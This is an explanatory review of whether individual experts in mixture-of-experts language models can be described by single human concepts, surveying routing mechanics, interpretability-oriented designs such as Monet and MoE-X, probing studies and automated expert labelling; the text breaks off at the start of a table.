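# Whether individual experts stay interpretable in large mixture-of-experts language models

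## What is an interpretable expert, and what changes as a model grows?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses only some of its parameters, the numbers learned in training, for each token. An ordinary ("dense") model uses all of its parameters for every token. An MoE model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router, a small learned function that sends each token to a few experts. Developers use this design to save computation. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes an open model, OLMoE-1B-7B, that has 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion of them for each token.

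The mixture-of-experts design might also help interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's internal computations in human terms. If each expert handled one recognisable thing, such as legal citations or closing brackets, researchers could understand parts of the model without training anything further. Some small models seem to contain experts like this. It is unclear whether large ones do, partly because "interpretable" and "large" can each mean several things.

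### From a transformer layer to an MoE layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers built to one plan. Each token enters the stack as a vector, and its vector at a given layer is its hidden state. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (FFN) then processes each token separately. Both parts compute an update and add it to the vector they received. With the normalisation steps left out:

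$$r \leftarrow r + \text{Attention}(r), \qquad r \leftarrow r + \text{FFN}(r)$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can split it into its terms and estimate how much any one component contributed to the final prediction.

An MoE layer keeps the attention part and replaces the single feed-forward network with $N$ experts, each a feed-forward network of its own. Let $x$ be the hidden state that reaches the router. The router is usually one matrix with a row $w_i$ for each expert, and expert $i$ gets the score

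$$s_i = w_i \cdot x$$

to which some models add a constant. The $k$ experts with the highest scores form the selected set $S$. A softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to one, fixes how much each selected expert counts, and the layer's output is the weighted sum:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in this form, but models vary in the details. OLMoE applies the softmax over all $N$ experts, so the weights of the selected ones sum to less than one. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, uses a different function to compute its scores.

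Take a toy layer with four experts, of which the router selects two, and a token whose hidden state is $x = (2, 1)$.

| Expert | Router row | Score | Weight | Expert's output | Weighted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.73 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.73) |
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | none | not computed | none |
| 3 | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 0.27 | (4, 0) | (1.08, 0) |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −1.0 | none | not computed | none |

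The layer's output is (1.08, 0.73), and adding it to the residual stream gives (3.08, 1.73). Expert 3 has the smaller weight but moves the hidden state further because its output is larger. A study that records only which experts the router selects will therefore miss how much each one changes the hidden state.

Yoon and colleagues also work out that, for a given token, the prediction error gives no training signal to experts the router does not select, because their outputs never enter the computation. An expert therefore adapts only to the tokens routed to it, which is a reason to expect some specialisation.

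Two common design choices complicate that expectation. The first is load balancing, which is any training measure that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. OLMoE's training penalizes uneven use, while DeepSeek-V3's instead adjusts a bias on each expert's score. Under perfect balance, each expert would process a share $k/N$ of all tokens, which in OLMoE is one token in eight. Few human concepts are that common. Real routers fall well short of perfect balance, but load balancing still works against an expert that responds only to one rare concept.

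The other choice is whether to include a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of routing. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), the shared expert is meant to hold knowledge useful for all tokens, so that the routed experts do not each store a copy. Muennighoff and colleagues found shared experts ineffective and left them out.

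### Concepts, neurons and experts

A unit of a network is monosemantic if it responds to one concept, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Most work on this question has concerned neurons, the individual numbers that a feed-forward network computes between its input and its output. Neurons in dense models are often polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can store more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, with some overlap. To separate the overlapping concepts, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's hidden states. It learns directions, called features, that each tend to match one concept. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) cites the resources needed to do this for every layer as a reason to try interpreting experts directly.

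Each expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the largest open models of 2026, has 3,072 neurons. Every one of those neurons could be monosemantic while the expert as a whole did many unrelated jobs. Herbst and colleagues also assume that the router sends each expert a related family of tokens, and they conclude that an expert made of monosemantic neurons will perform one higher-order task. Their conclusion depends on that assumption about routing, but researchers disagree about whether routing follows meaning, the token itself or its position. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, argue that findings from both sides of this dispute can hold at once. In the six models they examined, experts served several subject domains, but the router favoured experts that held a disproportionate number of the neurons specialised for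 a given domain.

### Four tests for a concept-aligned expert

A concept-aligned expert is one whose selection and effect can both be described by one human concept. To count as one, an expert should pass four tests:

1. One description predicts when the router selects it.
2. Its output promotes content that matches the description.
3. Removing it harms that content and little else.
4. No other expert does the same job.

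The prediction test has two halves, and it is easy to run only one. Suppose that closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, make up one token in a thousand, and that a single OLMoE expert with a balanced load processes all of them. The label "closes LaTeX brackets" then predicts perfectly where those brackets go, but they are less than 1% of the tokens the expert processes, and the label doesn't describe the rest. Researchers who collect only the texts on which an expert responds most strongly may never see those other tokens.

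For the output test, researchers use the additive structure of the residual stream. The model's last step compares the final vector with a stored vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary, and the higher the match, the likelier the token. One can put a single expert's weighted output $v = g_i E_i(x)$ through the same step:

$$A_{v \to t} = \tilde{v} \cdot u_t$$

where $\tilde{v}$ is $v$ after a linear approximation of the final normalisation. This is direct logit attribution. An expert labelled "completes idioms" should score high for "room" after "the elephant in the". The method captures only the direct route from the expert to the prediction, though. What an early expert writes may matter mainly because later layers use it, and early outputs translate poorly into vocabulary anyway.

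Attribution is also calculated on an intact model, and only an intervention shows what the model would do without the expert. One way to intervene is to set the expert's output to zero, which measures what it was contributing. In the toy layer above, doing this to expert 3 leaves (0, 0.73). The other way is to bar the router from choosing the expert, which measures how well the layer works without it, and the loss may be much smaller. In the toy layer, barring expert 3 brings in expert 2 with weight 0.18 and raises expert 1's weight to 0.82. Both tests need a control, because a drop in performance on legal text means little if performance on recipes drops just as much.

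If removing an expert does no harm, either the expert was doing nothing of note or another expert could do the same thing. The uniqueness test is meant to distinguish these cases, for instance by removing suspected duplicates together. Substitution experiments can help too. Yoon and colleagues tested the last layer of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B on correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. They replaced the eight experts chosen by the router with 32 other sets of eight, drawn from the 32 highest-scoring experts. For 78.7% of tokens, the alternative sets still gave the right next token an average probability above 90%. This means that on most tokens, removing one expert would probably look harmless whatever its role. It doesn't prove that experts are duplicates, because some of the sets shared members with the original and the swap affected one layer at a time.

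Studies often run only one of the four tests, often in a weak form. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, note that developers' reports typically compare how often experts are active on text from different domains. This comparison is a coarse version of the prediction test. Even if an expert is twice as active on biology as on law, "biology" may be a poor description of what it processes. Herbst and colleagues run both the prediction test and the output test, and they recommend removal experiments as a check on their labels.

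### What "scale" bundles together

People usually call a model larger when it has more total parameters, but at least four other things tend to change too: the number of experts per layer, the number of layers, the amount of training data, and the routing sparsity (routing is sparser when a smaller share of a layer's experts is active per token). The table shows the architecture of seven open models, with shared experts excluded from the expert counts and listed in their own column.

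| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | MoE layers | Experts per layer | Active per token | Shared | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.9B | 1.3B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 0 | 12.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9B | 3.6B | 24 | 32 | 4 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5B | 3.3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 0 | 6.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 46.7B | 12.9B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3/R1 | 671B | 37B | 58 | 256 | 8 | 1 | 3.1% |
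| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 49B | 61 | 384 | 6 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 104B | 92 | 896 | 16 | 2 | 1.8% |

The OLMoE row comes from its developers, Muennighoff and colleagues, except for the layer count, which comes from Yoon and colleagues. The rows for the two largest models also come from their developers, in the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the *Kimi K3* model card. Yoon and colleagues are the source for the Qwen3 row and for the expert counts of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open model, whose parameter counts come from *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) gives DeepSeek-V3's expert counts. DeepSeek-V3's layer count and Mixtral's parameter and layer counts are the commonly cited values.

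A model with more parameters does not always have more experts. Mixtral has almost seven times as many parameters as OLMoE but a quarter as many experts in total (256 against 1,024), while Kimi K3 has more than 82,000 experts. gpt-oss-20b has three times as many parameters as OLMoE and half as many experts per layer, but it activates the same share of its experts for each token. Kimi K3 has more than twice as many experts per layer as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, yet it activates a slightly larger share of them for each token.

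Each of these quantities could affect interpretability differently. More experts per layer allow a finer division of labour, but they also leave more room for duplicates. They also increase the number of possible combinations. Mixtral's router can choose 28 different pairs of experts in a layer, while OLMoE's can choose about 4.4 billion sets of eight. A concept might correspond to a combination of experts even if no single expert in it has much meaning on its own. If the load is balanced, sparser routing gives each expert a smaller share of the text, about one token in 64 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared with one in four in Mixtral. This should favour narrow experts. With more layers, more experts work on hidden states that earlier experts have already changed, and there are more possible paths through the model.

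Training data is the easiest of the five to overlook because it isn't part of a model's architecture. OLMoE's developers trained it on 5.1 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion. This difference may affect what researchers find. Wang and colleagues suspect that an earlier model, OpenMoE, routed tokens mostly regardless of context because it was trained too little.

Comparing two models from one family is of limited help because several things can change with size at once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller version of V4-Pro, was trained on nearly the same amount of data, 32 trillion tokens, and also uses six experts per token. But it has 43 layers instead of 61, 256 experts per layer instead of 384, and narrower hidden states and experts. If V4-Pro's experts turned out harder to describe, any of these differences could be the cause.

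Newer models also differ in ways unrelated to size. In the first three MoE layers of both V4 models, a fixed hash function maps each token's ID number to certain experts, replacing the learned choice. Selection in these layers is perfectly predictable, but the tokens that share an expert need not have any concept in common.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from the upper rows of the table because the largest models are hard to run. Herbst and colleagues left DeepSeek-V3 out of their twelve-model study because they lacked the memory and computing power. They expect their findings to hold there because its routing is similarly sparse. Its active share is half that of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sparsest model they tested, so by their reasoning its experts should be even cleaner. But this argument relies only on routing sparsity, and DeepSeek-V3 also has ten more MoE layers than Qwen3-30B-A3B, twice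 as many experts in each, and 22 times the parameters.

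## What has been shown in models of a few billion parameters or less?

Some of the evidence that adding experts can make each one more interpretable comes from image classifiers. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) tests this by removing one expert at a time and recording how much accuracy the model loses on each class of image. Removing a perfectly monosemantic expert would eliminate accuracy on one class and leave the others unchanged. The results moved closer to that ideal as the number of experts rose. However, the test relies on a fixed list of classes, and language models have no equivalent list of concepts. Researchers working on language have tried three designs meant to produce interpretable parts, and a toy model meant to explain why experts might help.

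### Monet: 262,144 experts per layer

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, gave every layer of a language model 262,144 experts. They trained versions with 850 million, 1.4 billion and 4.1 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. Separate experts in such numbers would need far too much memory, so Monet assembles each expert from two halves. A layer stores 512 halves of each kind, and every pairing counts as an expert. In one of the two versions, expert $(i, j)$ computes

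$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

where $U_i$ and $b_i$ belong to the half that reads the hidden state, $V_j$ and $c_j$ belong to the half that writes the result, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Two experts with the same $i$ read exactly the same things, so the layer has far fewer independent parts than its expert count suggests. The experts are also tiny. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model each has 16 neurons.

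Park and colleagues list the tokens that most strongly activate some of these experts. One expert responds to the names of US states and another to chemical formulas. They cite two experts that respond to the token "Bay", one in "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian", as evidence that the router uses context and not just vocabulary.

Some of the printed examples don't fit the labels well, though. For the "Bay Area" expert, seven of the ten strongest examples are the word "Water" in the names of water authorities, some of them in Florida and Texas. For two other experts, spelling predicts the routing better than the label does. The expert labelled "Idiot" also responds to "idolatrous", which starts with the same token, and an expert listed under biology responds to "tortoise" but also to "tortured" and "tortilla".

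The larger tests use a mechanical rule instead of hand-picked examples. Park and colleagues sorted the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into 14 subjects. They assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as in any other subject. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, about 32% of experts met this threshold, and the rest were left as generalists. They then deleted all of one subject's experts and ran the exam again.

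On average, removing a subject's experts lowered the model's score by 2.7 percentage points in that subject and 0.2 points in the others. The losses in the targeted subject ranged from 5.5 points in chemistry and 4.7 in biology to 0.8 in law and 0.4 in the catch-all subject "Other". The selectivity is real, but some of the individual figures mean little. Guessing gets 25% on this exam, and the intact model scored 25.3% in mathematics, so its score there had little room to fall. The 4.1-point drop in engineering amounts to six questions out of 145.

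The results on programming languages are much stronger. Park and colleagues trained another 1.4-billion-parameter version on code and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. Deleting the Python experts, 3.6% of the total, cut the share of Python problems solved from 31.6% to 1.1%. The share solved in five other languages fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points. In one case, the altered model was asked to complete a Python function and wrote a shell script that starts a web server. JavaScript was harder to remove. Deleting three times as many experts cut the share of JavaScript problems solved only from 30.4% to 21.3%.

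They also removed experts whose activity correlated with toxic text. Removing 4.1% of experts lowered the probability of a toxic completion on provocative prompts from 93% to 77% and left average performance on general benchmarks unchanged.

Each of these experiments deletes thousands of experts, including 39,551 for biology. They show that Monet's routing separates subjects and programming languages, which is useful for removing a capability, but not that any single expert has a function a person could name or that no other expert has the same function. Park and colleagues had the model generate descriptions of its own experts, but they give only a few examples and list a quantitative test as future work.

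### MoE-X: eight large experts with sparse neurons

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) took almost the opposite approach. Their design, MoE-X, has eight large experts and activates two per token. They start from the fact that an MoE layer is mathematically the same as one very wide feed-forward layer in which most neurons are inactive for any given token. A wide layer has room to give each concept its own neuron, and inactive neurons cannot interfere with active ones.

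An ordinary expert still has many active neurons, so Yang and colleagues gave their experts ReLU activations, which set every negative value to exactly zero. Their router also estimates from each expert's weights how many of its neurons a token would activate, and gives priority to the experts with the lowest estimates.

Yang and colleagues tested the design on chess because a model that reads a game as text must keep track of the board, and researchers know what is on the board at every move. They trained eight-layer models on 16 million games. For each property of the board, such as a knight on a certain square, they found the neuron that detects it best and gave it an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. Coverage is the average of these scores over all properties. A second score measures how well the board can be reconstructed from the neurons together.

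MoE-X scored 0.428 on coverage and 0.840 on reconstruction. A dense model in the style of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, scored 0.356 and 0.608 with the same number of active parameters. But MoE-X was larger in total, with 16,384 neurons in the layer compared with the dense model's 4,096, and a score that takes the best neuron for each property tends to rise when there are more neurons to choose from. Yang and colleagues found that widening a dense model also raises coverage, which fits their theory but means that the experts themselves may not be responsible for MoE-X's higher score.

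They also ran Monet's design through the chess test, where it scored at most 0.312 on coverage, below the dense model. They suspect that building experts from shared halves ties the routing scores together, so experts cannot act independently. This is a fair reason for doubt but not a direct refutation, because the chess test scores neurons, while Park and colleagues make claims about pairings of halves and tested those claims on exam questions and code.

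Yang and colleagues trained small and medium versions of MoE-X on ordinary text, with 180 million and 555 million active parameters. A language model wrote a short description of each neuron from passages that activated it, then used the description to predict which new passages would activate the neuron. Across 1,000 randomly chosen neurons, the predictions were about as accurate for the small MoE-X as for sparse autoencoder features from the small GPT-2, and more accurate for the medium MoE-X. There was no autoencoder for the medium GPT-2, so the second comparison doesn't separate the effect of the design from that of size.

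Running the small GPT-2 with its autoencoder raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 22.8 to 31.6 on web text. The small MoE-X scored 19.4 without an autoencoder.

MoE-X offers very little evidence about whole experts. Yang and colleagues plotted the input weights of every neuron in the chess model and found that the weights formed visible clusters for four of the eight experts. The other results would look the same if each expert were a random collection of highly interpretable neurons.

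### Experts made of a single neuron

The gap between neurons and experts disappears if each expert is one neuron. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, built such a model, with about 80 million parameters and eight layers of 1,024 experts, 8,192 in all. Their experts are "rank-1", which means that each reads the hidden state $h$ along one direction, $a_i$, and writes along one direction, $b_i$:

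$$\Delta h = g_i\,\text{SiLU}(a_i \cdot h)\,b_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the routing weight and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The router represents each token and each expert as a vector in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose vectors are closest in direction to the token's.

Ternovtsii and Bilak labeled the experts by comparing each output direction with the model's vocabulary and reading the ten best-matching words. The words for one expert include "before, after, prior, earlier", and those for another include "London, Paris, Berlin, Rome". They judged 15% of the experts, about 1,200, to be clear specialists in ten categories, including time, places, numbers and emotions. Another 8% convert one kind of thing into another, such as verb stems into endings, and 12% collect very common tokens and formatting fragments. The remaining 65% are "moderately polysemantic".

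That last figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that rank-1 experts are "monosemantic by construction". The construction guarantees only that an expert always writes along the same line, and that line can point towards several unrelated groups of words because a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens has to share 1,024 dimensions.

The construction also does not guarantee that only one kind of input triggers an expert. If an expert reads along $a = (1, 1)$, a hidden state of $(2, 0)$ from a text about rivers and one of $(0, 2)$ from a text about courts both give $a \cdot h = 2$, so the expert writes the same thing for both. The router might send the expert only one of the two texts, but that has to be tested by experiment.

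The labels are based only on output words, so they address the output test but not the prediction test. The best evidence on what triggers these experts concerns grammar. In the first layer, more than 98% of the tokens that the most specialised experts process are function words, such as "were", "or" and "her". Ternovtsii and Bilak found that word frequency alone does not explain this, because the router also separated function words from content words that are about equally common.

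One study went further than most in testing its expert labels by intervention. Overwriting the output direction of an expert labelled "geographic" cut the probability of geographic words by 46% on relevant prompts and did not change it on others. Preventing the router from choosing a single expert cut the probability of time words by 34% in one case and of geographic words by 23% in another. The same test had no effect on numbers and almost none on connecting words like "moreover", because the router rarely chose those experts on the test prompts. Blocking a random expert also had no effect, but this is a weak control because few of a layer's 1,024 experts are active on any token, so a random one is usually idle. A better control would have been an equally active expert with a different label.

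Ternovtsii and Bilak steered a model by moving a token's routing position towards a chosen expert. Steering towards a time expert raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts, some on unrelated topics such as recipes. For other categories, the effect ranged from 84% for small numbers to 3% for social words. These figures are too high as measures of what one expert does, because moving the token changes its distance to every expert in the layer. Ternovtsii and Bilak give this as the reason why steering towards two experts in the same layer works badly.

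They also compared the experts selected for the word "bank" in two contexts, "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". This version of the model selects four experts at each of three successive steps within a layer. At each of the first two steps, the two contexts shared one of the seven experts used (14.3%). At the third step, they shared two of six (33.3%).

Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the routing is "genuinely semantic". The example shows that the token alone does not determine which experts process it. But it is a single pair of phrases, and the neighbouring words differ as well as the meaning. The comparison lacks a baseline, such as the overlap for "bank" between two different sentences about rivers. If "bank" shared only one expert there too, the low overlap in the example would not be evidence that routing depends on meaning.

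### A toy model of superposition with experts

Why should splitting a network into experts make it cleaner in the first place? Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, studied this in a network small enough to measure completely. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each standing for one feature, and most of them are zero at any time. Expert $e$ compresses the list into $m$ numbers and then tries to restore it:

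$$h = W^e x, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}\big((W^e)^\top h + b^e\big)$$

Because $m$ is smaller than $n$, the expert must either ignore some features or store them in overlapping directions, which is superposition. Each column of $W^e$ is the direction for one feature. Its length is close to one if the expert represents the feature fully and close to zero if the expert ignores it. The sum of the squared lengths, $\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2$, is therefore a rough count of the features that an expert holds. Dividing by $m$ and averaging over the experts gives the number of features per dimension:

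$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e} p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2}{m}$$

where $k$ is the number of active experts and $p_e$ is how often the router uses expert $e$. A network that stores 30 features in 20 dimensions scores 1.5, and anything above 1 indicates superposition.

Chaudhari and colleagues compared a dense network of 20 dimensions with MoE networks that divide the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network had the most features per dimension. The MoE networks had close to one, and the number fell as experts were added. This is because features stored in different experts cannot interfere with each other. However, the dense network reconstructed its input more accurately at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

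The comparison between 4, 10 and 20 experts needs care because $k$ also changed, from 1 to 2 to 5. The paper describes $p_e$ both as the probability that an expert is used and as its average routing weight. Probabilities of use add up to $k$, while routing weights add up to 1. If $p_e$ is the average routing weight, the formula would make networks with a larger $k$ look cleaner than they are. The two definitions agree when $k = 1$, as in the four-expert network, so that network's advantage over the dense network is the most reliable part of the result.

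Chaudhari and colleagues also give "monosemantic" a special meaning in this paper, using it for features that do not overlap, whether or not any single neuron matches one of them. An expert that represented five unrelated features in five separate directions would count as perfectly monosemantic, even though no single concept could describe it.

The router's initialization affects how many experts represent a feature cleanly. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks of ten experts from random starting values, and 461 of the 1,000 experts ended up with no cleanly represented feature. When they initialized the router to send each expert its own set of features, the number fell to 335. Experts tended to keep the most important of their initial features and represent it cleanly. When all features were equally important, every feature ended up in superposition.

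The same experiment came close to testing whether an expert's feature predicts when the router will choose that expert. Among ordinarily initialised experts with one clean feature, the router chose the matching expert 67% of the time when that feature was the only one present. It did so 18% of the time when other features were also present, compared with about 10% of the time on any input. Real text nearly always contains many features at once, so the 18% figure is probably the better guide.

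Chaudhari and colleagues also show that, under simple assumptions, an MoE network without superposition can match any dense network if every possible combination of features has its own expert. With 100 features and ten present at a time, this would take about 17 trillion experts. They say it is uncertain whether their findings transfer to real MoE models. Their network has no attention, its features are artificial and independent of each other, and it often activates only one expert.

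### Results from ordinary training

Researchers changed the architectures of Monet, MoE-X and the rank-1 model to make their parts easier to interpret. These models show what is possible in an MoE model, but developers of large models train for performance and cost, so the results for ordinary designs in the same experiments are a better guide to large models. The toy network has ordinary routing, but it doesn't process language.

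Another such comparison comes from reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, added small experts to a fixed 3-billion-parameter model. They found that standard training left the experts entangled, while extra training terms for sparse routing and distinct experts made them much easier to describe.

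| Measure | Ordinary training | Built for interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Chess: coverage of board properties | 0.424 (Switch) | 0.428 (MoE-X) |
| Chess: reconstruction of the board | 0.734 (Switch) | 0.840 (MoE-X) |
| Exam points lost in the target subject | 4.9 (OLMoE) | 2.7 (Monet) |
| Exam points lost in other subjects | 2.2 (OLMoE) | 0.2 (Monet) |
| Reward experts: share of top examples from one category | 60.8% | 84.8% |

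In the chess rows, Switch is a standard MoE design with the same number of experts as MoE-X and almost exactly the same coverage, so MoE-X's special design was not needed for coverage. Most of the gain in reconstruction comes from ReLU, which raises the score to 0.829 without MoE-X's special router. These results make individual neurons in ordinary MoE models look fairly promising for interpretability. Herbst and colleagues report the same for much larger pretrained models, where one neuron in an expert is often enough to detect a concept.

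OLMoE's whole experts were less specialised overall than Monet's. When Park and colleagues applied their labelling rule to OLMoE, no expert qualified as a specialist in any of the 14 subjects. They instead removed the experts most active in each subject, and scores in other subjects fell on average by almost half as much as scores in the target subject. The effect varied widely by subject. Removing the computer science experts lowered scores by 9.5 points in computer science and only 0.4 elsewhere, a more selective effect than Monet's for the same subject. For psychology the losses were 0.9 and 0.7 points, so the experts most active on psychology questions were barely specialised in psychology.

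## Can one description cover an expert in a model of 7 to 30 billion parameters?

Sorting OLMoE's experts by exam subject revealed few specialists, but an expert could have one clear job unrelated to exam subjects. Two studies from 2026 looked for such jobs, partly in the same models, and reached opposite conclusions. Herbst and colleagues had a language model write a one-sentence label for each of more than a thousand experts and found most of the labels accurate. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, concluded that no single concept explains when a router selects an expert. Much of the disagreement comes from what each group tried to describe, and some from how they scored the descriptions.

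### Reading a concept from one neuron

Before labelling whole experts, Herbst and colleagues compared the neurons inside them with those in dense models. They tested six MoE models and six dense ones on 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX, 20 elements of computer code and 10 simple properties of a token, such as containing a digit. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept.

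Their method, k-sparse probing, measures how well a classifier can recognise a concept from only $k$ neurons. Let $h_j$ be the activation of neuron $j$, and let $y$ be 1 for tokens that are examples of the concept and 0 for the others. Each neuron gets the score

$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\big|$$

which is the gap between its average activations on the two groups. A neuron that averages 2.0 on nouns and 0.1 on everything else scores 1.9 for "noun". The researchers keep the $k$ neurons with the highest scores and train a simple linear classifier on those alone, for values of $k$ from 1 to 64. If one neuron does nearly as well as 64, the model has a neuron more or less dedicated to the concept. If accuracy climbs steeply with $k$, the model spreads the concept over many neurons.

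Herbst and colleagues report the classifier's F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision $P$ is the share of the classifier's "yes" answers that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of true examples it finds.

They trained these classifiers on every feed-forward layer of each dense model and on every expert of each MoE model, and kept the best result for each concept. MoE models beat dense models with similar numbers of active parameters on nearly every concept. The gap was widest at $k=1$, where the best expert often scored almost as high with one neuron as with more.

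Herbst and colleagues tested whether MoE models score higher only because they have more total parameters. They compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about as many total parameters. OLMo-7B's neurons scored lower, even though it uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Among the MoE models, scores tended to rise as routing became sparser. Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates a sixteenth. The researchers conclude that sparser routing makes neurons more monosemantic, which is consistent with earlier results from toy networks.

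### A comparison that favours models with many experts

The design of this comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of MoE models. This is an inference from the published method, not a measured result, but the study's appendices include no control for the problem.

At $k=1$, the method picks one neuron from each component (a dense layer or an expert), scores it, and reports the highest score across components. For each concept, that is the best of 32 scores in OLMo-7B, which has 32 feed-forward layers, and the best of 1,024 in OLMoE, which has 16 layers of 64 experts. Suppose the scores in every model follow a bell curve around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that no model's neurons are cleaner than another's. The best of 32 scores will average about 0.80, and the best of 1,024 about 0.86. The table extends the example to two more models.

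| Model | Share of experts active | Attempts per concept | Test tokens per attempt | Average best score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 1,250 | 0.80 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | about 310 | 0.84 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | about 160 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.3% | 6,144 | about 80 | 0.89 |

The example contains no real difference by construction, yet it reproduces both of the study's findings, the gap between MoE and dense models and the trend with routing sparsity. Among these models, sparser routing coincides with more experts, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

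The fourth column adds to the problem. For MoE models, Herbst and colleagues kept only the tokens that the router sent to the expert being tested, and they tested each classifier on a quarter of those. If the load is balanced, that leaves about 80 test tokens per expert in Qwen3, compared with 1,250 per layer in a dense model. With a true success rate of 80%, the typical sampling error is about one percentage point on 1,250 tokens and between four and five points on 80 tokens. Noisier scores spread more widely, so the highest score overstates the true success rate by more. Herbst and colleagues don't describe using a separate set of tokens to choose the highest scorer before measuring its score.

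Discarding tokens can also change the mix of examples and non-examples. A classifier that always answers "yes" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share $p$ of true examples, so its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Always answering "yes" scores 0.67 on a balanced set. But if the router sends an expert nearly all of the numerals and few other tokens, numerals might make up 90% of the tokens it receives, and always answering "yes" would score 0.95 without using the neuron. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. Their score therefore measures the router and the neuron together, while a dense layer has no router to filter its tokens.

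The result still deserves some weight. Each dense attempt uses the neuron with the highest average activation out of 11,008 in its layer, while each OLMoE attempt uses the best of 1,024. OLMoE therefore has 32 times as many attempts as OLMo-7B but only about three times as many neurons to choose from. Real experts also differ from one another, and if one of them has a clean neuron for a concept, finding it is a legitimate discovery. Herbst and colleagues say they wanted to compare the upper limits of both designs.

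Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) partially replicated the finding in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*. They used the same probing method on 20 kinds of user preference, such as formal or casual style, and found a similar gap at every $k$. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives a classifier that always answers "yes" 50% whatever the mix of tokens, so an uneven mix is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, they too kept only routed tokens, and they chose the best expert by its accuracy on the test tokens.

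A better control would cut each layer of OLMo-7B into slices of 1,024 neurons, treat each slice as an expert, and test it on as few tokens as an expert gets. Even if MoE neurons still did better, the finding would cover only the best neuron for each of 58 concepts in a model with about a million neurons, so it would not show what a typical expert does.

### Labelling whole experts

Herbst and colleagues labelled all the experts in eight layers of OLMoE, three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three layers of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They ran each model on 2 million tokens of public text, cut into snippets of 32 tokens, and ranked the snippets for each expert by

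$$\text{score}(s, E_i) = \max_{x \in s}\; g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert$$

This is the largest change that expert $i$ makes to the residual stream anywhere in snippet $s$. Unlike the routing weight alone, it takes the size of the expert's output into account.

They kept the 40 highest-ranked snippets for each expert. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read 20 of these, along with the words that the expert's output most promoted at each peak, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. In a separate step to test the label, Gemini read ten of the remaining snippets mixed with ten from other experts in the same layer, and judged which ones fitted the label.

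Most labels scored above 0.8, and many of those for Qwen3 scored above 0.9. Herbst and colleagues again attribute Qwen3's higher scores to its sparser routing, but they labelled only three models, which also differ in size, depth and training data.

The labels fall into a few kinds of role, which tend to appear at different depths:

| Role | Example | What it responds to | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
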